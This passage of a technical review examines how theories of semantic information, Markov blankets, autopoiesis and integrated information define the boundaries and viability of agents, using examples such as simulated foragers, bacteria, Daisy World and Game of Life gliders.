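The intervention now applies at every step. It replaces the system's response to the exact state of the environment with its average response to a group of states, and it does not change how the environment responds to the system. Under full scrambling, the system in the example registers A or B at random and finds the food half the time. The definitions of amount, efficiency and content still apply, with transfer entropy replacing mutual information. The definition of the thermodynamic multiplier does not, because there are several ways to calculate the thermodynamic requirements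 of transfer entropy.

Transfer entropy includes every effect of the environment on the system, including being fed. If we fully scrambled the transfer entropy of the food-seeking agent, its satiation would recover as often as the average for agents in its state, whether or not food was nearby. The intervention would therefore disrupt eating as well as sensing. To find out what sensing contributes to survival, one has to scramble the sensor without changing the food supply, as the researchers who first applied the measure to simulated organisms did. This requires identifying the system's sensors, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert count as an advantage of their framework not to need.

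### Noisy foragers and bacteria that can't count

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that moves in a straight line until it detects food within a distance $R$. It then turns towards the food and collects it once it is within a shorter distance $r$. They added random error to the direction of the forager's turns and measured viability as its average lifetime over 10,000 runs at each of 200 levels of error. The full set of states was too large to handle, so they calculated the transfer entropy using only the forager's heading, whether it had a target, and the position of the nearest food.

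Small errors made almost no difference to the forager's lifetime, but once errors passed a certain size, its lifetime fell sharply. This is because a forager that heads for food at distance $R$ with an angular error $\theta$ passes within $R\sin\theta$ of it, and misses if this is more than $r$. If $R$ is twice $r$, errors of up to 30 degrees either way are harmless. This range is a sixth of the full circle, so the forager needs $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, bits each time it detects food. If $R$ is ten times $r$, it needs about 5 bits. Sowinski and colleagues call this minimum the *semantic threshold*. It does not depend on the forager's speed or on how fast it uses energy, and it was the same when the forager searched by a random walk.

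The original 2018 definition does not quite fit this result. Even a harmless error makes the forager travel a little further, which slightly shortens its life. The definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, so it would allow no error, and a perfect sense of direction carries infinitely many bits. In their own example, Kolchinsky and Wolpert rounded viability to five decimal places to avoid results that depended on numerical error.

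In *Semantic Information in MC*, Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the tolerance explicit by looking for the smallest transfer entropy that left a simulated bacterium with at least 90 per cent of its normal chance of survival. The bacterium lives on a grid of 100 squares with a moving source of nutrients. It counts the nutrients in its immediate surroundings, from zero to nine, keeps going if the number has not fallen, and otherwise turns at random. The researchers limited how high it could count and recorded how many bacteria were alive after 200 steps. When nutrients were scarce, counting to three was enough. At two or three times the supply, the bacterium had to count to four, because with a lower limit it would often reach its maximum count and could no longer tell whether the number of nutrients was rising.

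The tolerance also changes the treatment of harmful information. Brand and colleagues allow any intervention that leaves viability high enough, including one that increases it. An agent that used its senses only to avoid food would have some semantic information by the 2018 definition but none by theirs, because scrambling all its information about its surroundings would increase its viability.

Both studies found that information matters less for survival when food is plentiful. When food was scarcest, the bacterium's chance of survival rose roughly in proportion to its transfer entropy. With more food, its chance of survival levelled off once transfer entropy was high enough. If the forager moves fast enough through a rich environment, it runs into food more quickly than it uses energy, so it lives almost indefinitely even with a completely random sense of direction.

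## Using semantic information to detect agents

In the simulations of foragers and bacteria, the researchers decided what the agent was before they measured anything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that semantic information could also be used to find agents. They propose that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more it qualifies as an autonomous agent. Someone could take a model of the world with no agent marked in it, calculate the semantic information for each way of dividing it into system and environment, and look for agents where the result is highest.

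They also suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for being alive, though perhaps not sufficient. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022), a review of artificial life research, presents the link with agency as a conjecture. It also describes an alternative by David Krakauer and co-workers, who look for divisions in which the system's past predicts its future well. A rock could do well by that standard, because its present state predicts its state next year very well, but it has almost no semantic information.

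### Searching over timescales, starting points and divisions

The search would cover three things that the analyst otherwise has to choose: the timescale, the initial distribution, and the division into system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert write out the search over initial distributions, with the other two fixed:

$$p^\star = \underset{q}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\Delta V(q)$$

Here $q$ is any joint distribution of initial states, $\Delta V(q)$ is the value of information when the system and environment start from $q$, and $p^\star$ is the distribution that maximises this value. They describe $p^\star$ as the distribution the system is "best fit for" in an informational sense. One could also maximise over timescales and divisions in the same way.

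The 2018 paper carries out none of these searches and leaves open whether to maximise the value of information, the amount of semantic information, the thermodynamic multiplier or something else. It therefore does not find the border of any agent, even in its own example of five locations and a piece of food, which specifies the agent in advance.

The search over timescales looks fairly well behaved. At $\tau = 0$ the value of information is zero, because scrambling changes which system is paired with which environment but not the systems themselves. It returns to zero once $\tau$ is so long that every system has died, with or without its information. If information helps the system at all, the value must peak in between.

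The initial distribution we find depends on what we maximise. Suppose we keep the food-seeking agent in the middle of its five locations with a correct target, and vary only where the food is likely to be.

| Possible food locations, all equally likely | Amount of semantic information | Scrambled agents that starve |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.37 bits | 24% |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.58 bits | 44% |
| 1, 5 | 1 bit | 50% |

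The amount of semantic information is greatest in the middle row. The value of information is greatest in the bottom row, because each death adds 100 bits of entropy in this model. So we would conclude that the agent is best suited to a world where the food is sometimes within reach if we searched by amount, but to a world where it is never within reach if we searched by value.

The choice of division matters most for a theory of agents. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their measures, unlike mutual information, treat the two sides of a division differently, because the measures depend on the system's viability, not the environment's. A bacterium has semantic information about the nutrient solution around it, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert would not expect the solution to have any about the bacterium.

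We can check this claim in their five-location model by calling the food the system and the agent the environment. If the agent knows where the food is, the food is gone by the fifth step, so its entropy is zero. If we scramble the information, the food has a 24 per cent chance of remaining, split equally between the two ends, and its entropy is 1.03 bits. (These figures ignore the small chance that the food vanishes by itself.) Measured by negative entropy, the information is therefore worth about +1 bit to the food, even though it leads to the food being eaten. This absurd result arises because the model has five states in which the food exists and only one in which it is gone. If we assign 100 bits of entropy to "gone", as Kolchinsky and Wolpert do for dead agents, the value becomes −23 bits.

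The food has 1.37 bits of semantic information about the agent, whichever entropy we assign to eaten food, and the agent has the same amount about the food. The two amounts are equal because the measure includes every bit that changes viability, for better or worse. A search for the largest amount of semantic information would therefore not distinguish the agent from the food, but a search for the largest value would, provided that the modeller had given eaten food a high entropy.

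The highest score might also belong to only part of an organism. Suppose the search compares a food-storing bird with its brain. If the brain alone is the system, the rest of the bird is part of the environment, and whatever the brain registers about hunger or posture counts as information about the environment. Much of this information affects the brain's viability, because the brain dies if the body does. The brain could therefore score higher than the whole bird, much as Albantakis's causal borders left out an animat's sensors and motors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a separate measure of "internal" semantic information, which one part of a system has about another and might use to keep conditions in the body stable. But identifying which information is internal requires first dividing the system from its environment.

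The search would also take a lot of computation. A model with $n$ variables has $2^n - 2$ divisions, counting each division twice because either part can be the system. For each division, computing the value of information requires comparing only two distributions, the actual one and the fully scrambled one. Computing the amount of semantic information also requires searching over the ways to group the environment's states. There are 52 ways to group five states and 115,975 ways to group ten.

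### Deciding what counts as continuing to exist

Any such search depends on the viability function the scientist chooses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, and they acknowledge two weaknesses in it. First, a system can have low entropy without being alive. If every bacterium in a sample ended up in the same dead arrangement, the entropy would be zero and the viability as high as possible. Second, a system can turn into something else without losing viability, as a human might in becoming a rhinoceros, because both have low entropy. They say that whether this is a fault depends partly on what one means by self-maintenance.

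One alternative is to measure the probability that the system is in its viable set, the states in which it can still maintain itself. By this measure, the food-seeking agent's information raises its chance of survival by about 24 percentage points, and the result no longer depends on how many bits we assign to death. However, someone has to specify the viable set. We may be sure that some arrangements of a bacterium's atoms are alive without being able to list them. Beer and his co-workers could derive the viability region of a glider because they knew the one rule that governs every cell of its world.

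Another alternative is the distance from thermodynamic equilibrium:

$$D(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

where $p$ is the system's actual distribution and $\pi$ is its equilibrium distribution. If one separated the system from its environment and connected it to a single heat bath at temperature $T$, one could extract at most $k_BT\cdot D$ of work as it settled from $p$ to $\pi$. For a molecule that is certain to be folded, but would be folded half the time at equilibrium, $D$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

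This measure has a clear physical meaning, but it is undefined for many of the systems it is supposed to describe. At equilibrium, probability does not circulate among the states. A Bénard cell, which lies between a hot surface and a cold one, settles into a steady state in which probability does circulate, so it has no equilibrium distribution $\pi$ from which to measure a distance. One could measure the size of the flow instead, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that it need not be clearly related to the capacity for self-maintenance. For example, a bonfire dissipates energy much faster than a mouse but is less able to maintain itself.

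Researchers can also define viability in terms of a particular resource. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) applies the semantic information framework to an agent that uses what it knows to compute its next action. The agent's viability could be the free energy it extracts, or the change in its supply of a resource such as carbon or phosphorus.

Choosing among so many options may seem to reintroduce the observer's goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that a viability function applies to every physical system and that almost any other goal requires survival. They also suggest that it might be possible to derive viability from the dynamics, for example from the states towards which the system and its environment tend to settle.

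Later papers that Kolchinsky co-authored make stronger claims. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues call it an emergent property of the dynamics. Once someone has chosen a viability function, the dynamics do determine its value, but the same is true of a trader's profit. The reply in the 2018 paper is better because it gives a reason to treat survival differently from other goals. That reply works only for a function that applies to everything, and researchers using the framework have mostly chosen functions that fit the case they were studying.

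### Foragers, daisies and synthetic cells

In the main simulations by Sowinski and colleagues, a forager could detect food from four times as far away as it could collect it. Each run started with the forager's fuel tank half full and 1,000 pieces of food in a square whose sides were 100 times the collection distance.

Such a forager needs about 3.6 bits of information about direction each time it detects food, which allows an error of up to 14.5 degrees either way before it starts to miss. By their formula, a forager with that much error lives at least about 96 per cent as long as one with a perfect sensor. Runs with small errors averaged about 750 time steps, 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. By another of their formulas, a forager that turns in random directions survives for only 0.83 of the time a full tank lasts.

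They also calculated that the lifetime added by each extra bit, or "viability per bit", is highest near the threshold. They suggest that the threshold might help to explain how a system becomes an autonomous agent. However, the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two distances. If the forager could collect food from twice as far away, it would find food more easily and would need only 2.6 bits per detection. The number of bits a forager needs therefore measures how precisely it has to aim, and a better-equipped forager would count as less of an agent.

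*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) applies the framework to a whole planet. It adapts Daisy World, a model in which black daisies warm the planet by absorbing sunlight and white daisies cool it by reflecting sunlight. As the star brightens, white daisies replace black ones and the temperature stays within the range daisies can tolerate. In the new version, the star's brightness also fluctuates at random.

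The model has four variables: the areas covered by black and by white daisies, the planet's temperature, and the star's brightness. There are 14 ways to divide them into agent and environment. The researchers chose the daisies as the agent because this fits the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life helps to regulate conditions on its planet. They measured viability as the share of the habitable area that daisies cover. With so few variables, one could try all 14 divisions, but this measure makes sense only when the daisies are part of the agent. Negative entropy could measure viability for any division, but because the cover of extinct daisies is always exactly zero, they would get a perfect score unless one assigned extra entropy to extinction.

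Viability rose with the amount of information the daisies shared with the temperature and the star, with sharp increases at about 2.5 and 3.5 bits out of a possible 4.64. These figures depend on how finely the researchers divided the values of each variable. The researchers suggest that daisies might need about 3.5 bits to become established and about 2.5 to persist.

To save computation, they did not scramble anything, and they do not assert a strict semantic threshold. Without scrambling, it is hard to tell whether the information keeps the daisies alive. Once daisies die out, their cover stays at zero, and a constant value cannot carry information about anything. Low viability would therefore coincide with low information even if the information had no effect on survival.

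Bartlett and colleagues also describe a study of coupled oscillator networks by Sowinski, Frank and Ghoshal, in which semantic thresholds depended on how the network was connected. They then describe a possible laboratory experiment on a chemical garden, a mineral structure that grows in solution. Experimenters would use electrodes to apply a voltage that varies in an increasingly complex way, and see whether the garden's internal activity also became more complex. A positive result would show that the garden responds to the pattern. To show that the information is semantic, they would also have to find that it helps the garden last longer. Bartlett and colleagues include such a link to viability among their conditions.

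Synthetic cells are small artificial compartments that carry out some of the chemistry of living cells. *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment* (Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini, 2023) simulates synthetic cells among cancer cells. The cancer cells release a signal molecule, which triggers the synthetic cells to produce a drug that kills cancer cells. The paper examines stored semantic information. A follow-up, *On the Evaluation of Observed Semantic Information in Synthetic Cells* (Del Moro and Magarini, 2023), gives preliminary results on the information the cells acquire over time.

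*Semantic Information as a Measure of Synthetic Cells' Knowledge of the Environment* (Del Moro and Magarini, 2024) uses a system's ability to keep functioning as a proxy for its existence. This is reasonable for an organism, which soon dies if it stops functioning. It is less convincing for a cell designed to deliver a drug, because a cell that failed to respond to the signal would be useless to the patient but might last just as long. The information would then serve the designer's goal, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

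### A self-protecting controller and two organisms that can wait

Under this proposal, an ordinary thermostat has almost no semantic information, because a cold living room does not damage it. In this respect, the proposal does better than Friston's category of strange things, which includes thermostats.

Another example is a controller that protects its own circuits in weather that is equally likely to be hot or cold. It has sensed the weather and switched on a fan or a heater to match. If it chooses wrongly, its circuits fail and it enters a broken state, to which we assign 100 bits of entropy. With correct information, it always survives, and its final entropy is 1 bit, for the two possible settings. With scrambled information, it breaks half the time, and its final entropy is 51.5 bits.

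| Measure | Food-seeking agent | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1 bit |
| Semantic efficiency | 0.6 | 1 |
| Value of information | 22.1 bits | 50.5 bits |
| Thermodynamic multiplier | 9.5 | 50.5 |

The controller scores higher on every measure except the amount of semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert might accept it as a simple agent, since they allow that robots can be autonomous agents. Barandiaran and his co-authors would not, because it has no network of processes that regenerates its parts. A definition that excludes the controller would need a requirement like that, so semantic information would be only part of the definition.

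The opposite difficulty arises with organisms that can survive without knowing much. Suppose a tortoise remembers which of four valleys contains food (2 bits of information). Its fat reserves last a month, and we measure viability as its chance of survival. Over a week, scrambling its memory doesn't change that chance, so it has no stored semantic information. Over a year, the memory matters if the tortoise has time to search only two valleys before it starves. But if its reserves were large enough for it to search all four, it would survive without the memory, and its stored semantic information would be zero over any period.

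Kolchinsky and Wolpert could reply that the tortoise still has to recognise food when it gets there, which would count as observed semantic information. This reply does not help with a dormant bacterial spore, which neither moves nor feeds over a dry year. Moving spores from one dry place to another affects them as little as moving rocks between fields. One could accept that the spore is not an agent during that year, since it does nothing. But it is still alive, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that anything alive must have a high level of semantic information. The spore can meet that condition only if the chosen period is long enough to include its germination.

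## Attempts to restate one account in the terms of another

The accounts overlap enough that several researchers have tried to derive one from another. For example, if an autopoietic boundary were simply a Markov blanket, Friston's mathematics would apply to everything Beer counts as an individual, and biologists would not need a separate theory of self-production.

### Autopoiesis as a Markov blanket

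In *Life as we know it*, Friston lists autopoiesis among four attributes that he expects in almost any system with stable long-run statistics. Active states influence the outside, which does not act on them directly. They also tend to keep the system in its usual states, so the system appears to maintain itself. Friston saw that, on this account, lifelike behaviour might be everywhere. He speculated that living things have the Markov blankets with the lowest entropy, since a membrane changes more slowly than what lies on either side of it. But low entropy would pick out lasting boundaries whether or not the system makes them.

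In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) connect Markov blankets to *operational closure*, the enactive term for a network of processes that depend on one another. They argue that a cell exists by maintaining its boundary and that this boundary is its Markov blanket, so the blanket gives closure "a statistical formulation". They think this also explains how an organism can be distinct from its surroundings while depending on them for energy. The inside and outside are conditionally independent given the blanket, but the blanket's sensory and active states still connect them.

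Kirchhoff and his co-authors recognise that a definition based on Markov blankets alone would include too many systems. Their example is two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam, which the physicist Christiaan Huygens saw synchronise. They treat the beam as a Markov blanket between the pendulums. Once the pendulums are synchronised, we can infer the state of one from the state of the other, so we can describe each as inferring the other. They call this *mere active inference* and deny that it makes a pendulum autonomous.

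*Adaptive active inference* also requires a model that extends into the future. The system predicts the results of possible actions and takes the one with the lowest expected free energy. For example, an animal that cannot swim has to predict the danger of a river before it falls in. A pendulum with this ability would jump from beam to beam, looking for tiny movements that indicated the presence of other pendulums.

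This distinction brings the account closer to Barandiaran and his co-authors' requirement that an agent alter its own coupling to the environment. But the distinction concerns how a system controls its actions, not how it produces itself. A self-driving car that compares the predicted results of braking and swerving seems to meet the standard, although it makes none of its own parts. Conversely, Kirchhoff and colleagues say that the sea squirt, which eats its own brain after attaching itself to a suitable spot, settles into mere active inference. By their definition it is then no longer autonomous, even though it still feeds and repairs its tissues.

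They also write that any system with a blanket "will embody recurrent processes of autopoietic self-generation". That cannot be right if the pendulums have a blanket, because no pendulum generates itself.

### Production and statistical independence

Ezequiel Di Paolo, the philosopher Evan Thompson and Beer replied to this literature in *Laying down a forking path* (2022), arguing that Friston and others confuse autopoiesis with persistence. A crystal growing in a solution organises itself, holds together and lasts, which are the properties Friston associates with autopoiesis. But it is not autopoietic, because it does not keep regenerating the processes that formed it.

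A Markov blanket relates variables, whereas closure relates processes that produce one another's conditions. Two droplets could have the same chemistry inside, but one has a durable plastic wall and the other has a lipid wall that decays and that its own reactions rebuild. Both have a Markov blanket if, in each, the inside and outside are independent given the state of the wall. But only the second droplet falls apart if the reactions stop.

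The result is similar in the Game of Life, where a glider's off cells shield its on cells from outside influence for one step, somewhat like a Markov blanket. They do so only because Conway's rule lets a cell affect no cell beyond its immediate neighbours in one step, so the outer cells of an empty patch shield its interior in the same way.

Di Paolo and colleagues also point out that closure allows the outside to affect the inside directly. Ionising radiation passes through a cell's membrane. When a virus gets its DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium may destroy that DNA inside the cell with its CRISPR-Cas system. The bacterium maintains its distinctness partly by dealing with such influences after they have entered. They call these cases a challenge to the free-energy theory, not an incompatibility with it, because a free-energy theorist might redefine "internal" and "external" to fit them.

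A related objection is that the free-energy principle tends to treat every exchange as information. Water quenches thirst and weightlessness makes an astronaut's body less dense, but neither does so by giving the body information. Friston's equations can accommodate both by counting any influence from outside as sensory, but "sensory" then has little to do with sensing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's transfer entropy has the same problem, because it counts being fed as a transfer of information.

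### History and the steady state

Di Paolo and colleagues use the word "incompatibility" only for the steady state. A steady-state density does not change, but an adaptive organism changes its coupling to the environment, and over a lifetime it may change which constraints and even which variables matter. They conclude that one cannot assume a steady state and also accept the enactive account of adaptivity.

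A made-up animal with two paths to water shows what is at stake. On its first trip it chooses either path with equal probability, and each trip makes the path it took more likely next time. If it has gone left on $L$ of its $n$ trips so far, it goes left again with probability

$$\frac{L+1}{n+2}$$

If an animal goes left on the first trip, it goes left on the second with probability 2/3. If it goes left on both, it goes left on the third with probability 3/4. In the long run each animal settles on its own proportion of left turns, and every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely. One animal in five ends up going left more than 80 per cent of the time, although the average over all animals is half. In 2013 Friston assumed that the share of time a system spends in a state equals the probability of finding it in that state. The two differ for these animals because chance early turns permanently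 affect how often an animal goes left.

The example supports Di Paolo and colleagues' objection to the steady state, but not their stronger claim that adaptive change must alter the laws of the system. The animal always follows the same rule, and its habit is stored in two of its variables, $L$ and $n$. Gaul made a similar point about adaptivity, and Beer's gliders respond to their surroundings under a rule that never changes. A system that follows a fixed law can still depend on its history, but it cannot be in a steady state if the effects of that history never fade.

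Di Paolo and colleagues anticipate two replies. One could treat a whole life as a single steady state in which the organism switches among familiar routines, but that does not account for learning to drive for the first time. Or one could allow a series of temporary steady states, but the theory would then not explain the transitions between them, which adaptivity is supposed to explain.

Replies from the free-energy side mostly drop the steady-state assumption. Ramstead, answering Raja and his co-authors rather than the enactivists, accepts much of the criticism of the steady-state version and describes it as one of several versions. He says the principle doesn't require a system to explore all its possible states, only that it have some measurable characteristics to which it returns. He notes that most biological processes help maintain set points, such as a normal body temperature. These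 set points can drift, which he says calls for additional structure in the model. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* argues that a formulation based on paths removes the need for any assumptions about steady-state statistics.

If the path-based version works, this incompatibility disappears, and Di Paolo and colleagues had allowed that a version without a steady state might change their conclusion. But the objection about production remains, because the plastic droplet's boundary also has a history, and describing that history would not make the droplet autopoietic.

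Some defenders of Markov blankets now treat self-production as something additional to the blanket. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* associates autopoiesis with mechanisms that generate, maintain and repair a blanket. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, 2022) suggest that a modeller could start with a blanket as a convenient description, then make the model more realistic by adding features such as self-producing processes. They think the blanket would still be useful for specifying the parts of the model that concern boundaries.

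*A Matter of Time* explicitly puts closure first and the Bayesian description second, which seems the most defensible way to combine the two accounts. Once biologists know which processes make up an organism, they can ask whether its boundary acts as a Markov blanket, but they cannot learn what produced a blanket just by finding one.

### Causal blankets and integrated information

Blankets based on momentary states also rule out some kinds of memory. Suppose the bird that hid food in a forest is asleep, and its senses and muscles are in the same state wherever the food is. If they form a strict blanket, any information the brain shares with the forest must also be present in their state at that moment. The brain therefore couldn't have any information about where the food is, even though Kolchinsky and Wolpert use such a memory as an example of information that keeps a bird alive.

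Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, raise this objection and propose a blanket based on prediction. They start with two processes, $X$ and $Y$, which the analyst has already designated as agent and environment. Two histories of the agent, $x$ and $x'$, belong in the same group if they lead to the same predictions about the environment's next state, whatever the environment's own history $y$:

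$$p(y_{t+1}\mid x,y) = p(y_{t+1}\mid x',y) \quad\text{for all } y \text{ and } y_{t+1}$$

The *active variable*, $A$, is the group to which the agent's history belongs. It is the minimum information about the agent's past needed to predict the environment's next state as well as possible. Swapping the roles of agent and environment gives the *sensory variable*, $S$, and $A$ and $S$ together form the causal blanket.

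Suppose a bell rings two seconds after someone presses a button, and time advances in steps of one second. To predict whether the bell will ring at the next step, we only need to know whether the person pressed the button one second ago. That is the active variable, and it excludes everything else about the person, including whether they are pressing the button now. The sleeping bird causes no difficulty either, because the blanket only has to carry the influences that pass from one moment to the next, not everything that the bird and the forest have in common.

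Rosas and his co-authors prove that every pair of processes has a causal blanket that is unique apart from relabelling. The proof does not require a steady state, so it applies to the animals with two paths to water. Estimating the probabilities, however, would require observing many such animals, because observing one shows only that animal's habit.

Since any division has a causal blanket, having one cannot be the mark of an agent. Even the two halves of a rock have one. Rosas and colleagues therefore measure how much the blanket leaves out, using a form of integrated information that compares the actual dynamics with the closest dynamics in which the two sides evolve separately:

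$$\tilde\varphi = \underbrace{T(A\to Y)+T(S\to X)}_{\text{carried by the blanket}} + \underbrace{I(X_{t+1};Y_{t+1}\mid\text{past})}_{\text{missed by the blanket}}$$

Here $T$ is transfer entropy. The last term is the information that the next states of the two sides share, given both pasts.

Two toy systems show the difference. In the first, one device tosses a fair coin at every step and another displays the result of the previous toss. In the second, two lamps go on and off at random, except that they always match if they matched at the start and always differ if they didn't.

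| System | Carried by the blanket | Missed by the blanket | $\tilde\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser and display | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linked lamps | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

One lamp's past does not help predict the other, so the blanket is empty. Yet anyone who knows one lamp's state at the next step and whether the lamps match can tell the state of the other. Rosas and colleagues conclude that it may be unsuitable to describe such a system as an agent perceiving and acting on an environment. They caution that the dependence that the blanket misses can also result from measuring a process too rarely.

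Albantakis would agree that a border should not cut through something strongly integrated, but she measures integration differently. Her measure would score the coin-tosser and display at zero, because the display does not affect the coin-tosser. In the four-node creature whose causal border enclosed $A$ and $B$, each node's next state depends separately on the present states. If the sensor's input is random, the missed part is therefore zero for every division, including the one between $A$ and $B$. So Rosas and colleagues' measure can be used to rule out some divisions, but it would not identify her border.

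The accounts also differ on nesting. Integrated information theory keeps at most one of several overlapping sets, whereas Kirchhoff and colleagues propose blankets within blankets, from a cell's organelles up to an animal and parts of its surroundings. Baltieri and colleagues regard this as an advantage of the free-energy principle, because it lets a person and their cells be agents at the same time. Causal blankets also allow nesting, since each division has its own blanket.

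### Beliefs and semantic content

If a system's internal states encode beliefs about the outside, those states may also have meaning. In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) argue that the principle lets us assign semantic content to the internal states of a system far from equilibrium. They call their position a kind of fictionalism because it treats representations as useful fictions for explaining an organism, but they maintain that it still supports the idea that the organism's states are *about* something.

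Semantic content, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert define it, leaves out whatever makes no difference to survival. When the food-seeking agent in their model has location 2 as its target, someone describing it in terms of encoded beliefs would presumably say it believes the food is in location 2. But its semantic content is only that the food is in location 2, 3 or 4.

The two approaches can also differ on whether a correlation matters. In the earlier three-variable example of Friston's account, the average internal state always encoded the correct belief about the outside. If the system consists of the blanket and internal variables and starts at its steady state, scrambling its correlation with the external variable makes its entropy about 0.08 bits *lower* than the intact system's after half a unit of time. The difference then fades to zero. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's standard, the information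 is therefore slightly harmful.

This happens because the external variable tends to be displaced in the same direction as the blanket variable and holds the blanket variable away from its usual value. After scrambling, the external variable is as likely to push the blanket variable back as to hold it away. Ramstead and colleagues would not assign content to this system because it is at equilibrium, but the map from internal states to beliefs does not depend on that restriction. A system can therefore encode a correct belief without having information that helps it persist.

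Ramstead and colleagues also list the ability to "get it wrong" among the accepted requirements for a representation. This requirement is hard to meet if beliefs belong to average internal states, because in the three-variable example these states always encode the belief that the blanket justifies. The outside may be in an improbable state, but the belief is still the correct inference from the state of the blanket. Assigning beliefs to momentary internal states would allow mistaken inferences, but these would only be random fluctuations.

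### Beer's viability region in the scrambling test

Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a viability function, and they use negative entropy. Beer can derive the conditions under which a glider continues to exist, which raises the question of whether his result could be used instead. The answer below is an inference from the two methods, not a published result.

Suppose a glider heads either down and to the right or up and to the left, with equal probability, and there is always a block some distance behind it. Assume also that a collision between a glider and a block destroys both and leaves an empty grid. If we ignore the glider's exact position and form, a population in which every glider survives has an entropy of 1 bit, because the two headings are equally likely. If every glider crashed, the entropy would be zero, so negative entropy would be higher for extinction than for survival.

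We could instead measure the probability that a glider still exists at the end, which is higher for survival than for extinction. In the original arrangement, this probability is 1. Scrambling puts the block ahead of or behind each glider at random, so half the gliders crash and the probability falls to 0.5. The glider has 1 bit of stored semantic information about which side the block is on.

The glider's bit of information about the block does not make the glider an agent, because whoever set up the grid supplied the correlation. The block would have the same bit of information about the glider, since the collision destroys both.

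The analyst would still have to choose the timescale, the starting distribution, the division into system and environment, and a criterion for what counts as the same glider. Beer's full region can't be used directly in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula, because their viability function depends only on the states of the system, whereas his region covers the glider's 22 cells and 56 cells around it. The analyst would have to use only the part of his analysis that identifies a glider, and run the simulation to see whether one remains.

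The restatement would lose Kolchinsky and Wolpert's thermodynamic multiplier, which divides a benefit in bits by a cost in bits, because a change in the probability of survival is not measured in bits. To apply the test to a bacterium, one would also have to derive its viability region.

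## Agents that move, grow and replace their parts

Organisms move, grow and replace their molecules, but most of the accounts so far start by assigning the agent a fixed set of variables. If the variables describe fixed places, a bacterium soon swims out of those places, and if they describe specific particles, it gradually replaces those particles.

A glider is a simple example of the first problem. After eight steps, its five on cells are all in new positions. After 16 steps, it has moved four cells along the diagonal and occupies none of its original 22 cells, so defining the glider as those 22 cells would now pick out an empty patch of grid.

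### Fixed labels and successive borders

Friston labels each variable once as internal, external, sensory or active. In his simulated soup, the variables belonged to molecule-like elements, so the labels moved with the cluster. But an element kept its label even if its role changed. After Friston damaged the active elements, the sensory elements that moved into the interior were still labelled sensory.

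In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead argue that fixed labels are too restrictive in some cases and too permissive in others. With fixed labels, a flame travelling along a fuse doesn't count as a thing, because it burns different material at each moment, but any stretch of the fuse does, whether or not it is burning. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, likewise holds that the boundaries of biological agents are neither unique nor stationary.

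Kolchinsky and Wolpert also keep the division between system and environment fixed, and they leave growing systems to future work. Their food-seeking agent can move because its location is one of its variables. This works if the modeller already knows what the agent is. It is less useful for their proposal to search for agents, because a search that compares only fixed divisions could miss an agent that moves.

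Albantakis's causal borders are more flexible because we can recalculate them for every state. But Biehl points out that integrated information theory has no rule for deciding which set at one moment continues which set from the moment before. So when the four-node creature's sensor goes off and its border reappears, we can't say whether the same agent has returned. The calculation also measures how a set constrains its own elements one step later. But in the glider step worked through earlier, four new cells replaced four of the original 22, so some of what the glider constrained lay outside the original set.

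One remedy is to group variables from different times into larger units before calculating integrated information. Biehl objects that the same grouping then applies to every possible history. A grouping that joins cell 1 at one moment to cell 2 at the next fits something that moves to the right, but not something that stays in cell 1.

### Beer's light-cone rule

Under Beer's linking rule for gliders, a glider is the same one a step later if it lies entirely within the earlier glider's *light cone*, the set of cells it could have influenced. After one step, the light cone consists of the glider's 22 cells and the 24 cells around them. The glider that four outside cells turned round passes this test, so it is still the same glider, but an identical glider that appeared ten cells away would be a different one.

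The rule strongly affects conclusions about a population. When Beer started universes from random configurations, almost all the initial gliders broke up at the first step, and nearly all those present one step later were new. The number of gliders then rose to a peak after about 60 steps, for a wide range of starting densities. Only counting the gliders at each step would miss most of this turnover.

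The rule requires only that the earlier glider *could* have influenced the later one's cells, so something else may be the main cause of the later glider. The rule also works only if a glider can be recognised at every step. If two gliders collide and a glider emerges several steps later, the rule cannot connect that glider to either of the first two.

### Demski's argument about unpredictable paths

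Abram Demski's forum post *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* gives a more general objection to fixed boundaries, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. If a model's variables describe what is happening at each place and time, one can draw a Markov blanket around something that stays still or moves along a predetermined path. But an agent's path depends on its surroundings, so the model doesn't fix it in advance.

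Suppose a token moves around a ring of eight numbered squares, stepping left or right with equal probability. If it starts on square 1, it will next be on square 2 or square 8. A boundary around square 2 misses the token half the time, while a boundary around both squares always includes an empty one. Watching where the token goes doesn't help, because a Markov blanket depends on the model's probabilities before anyone learns the outcome. Adding a variable for the token's own state, wherever it is, requires having already identified the token.

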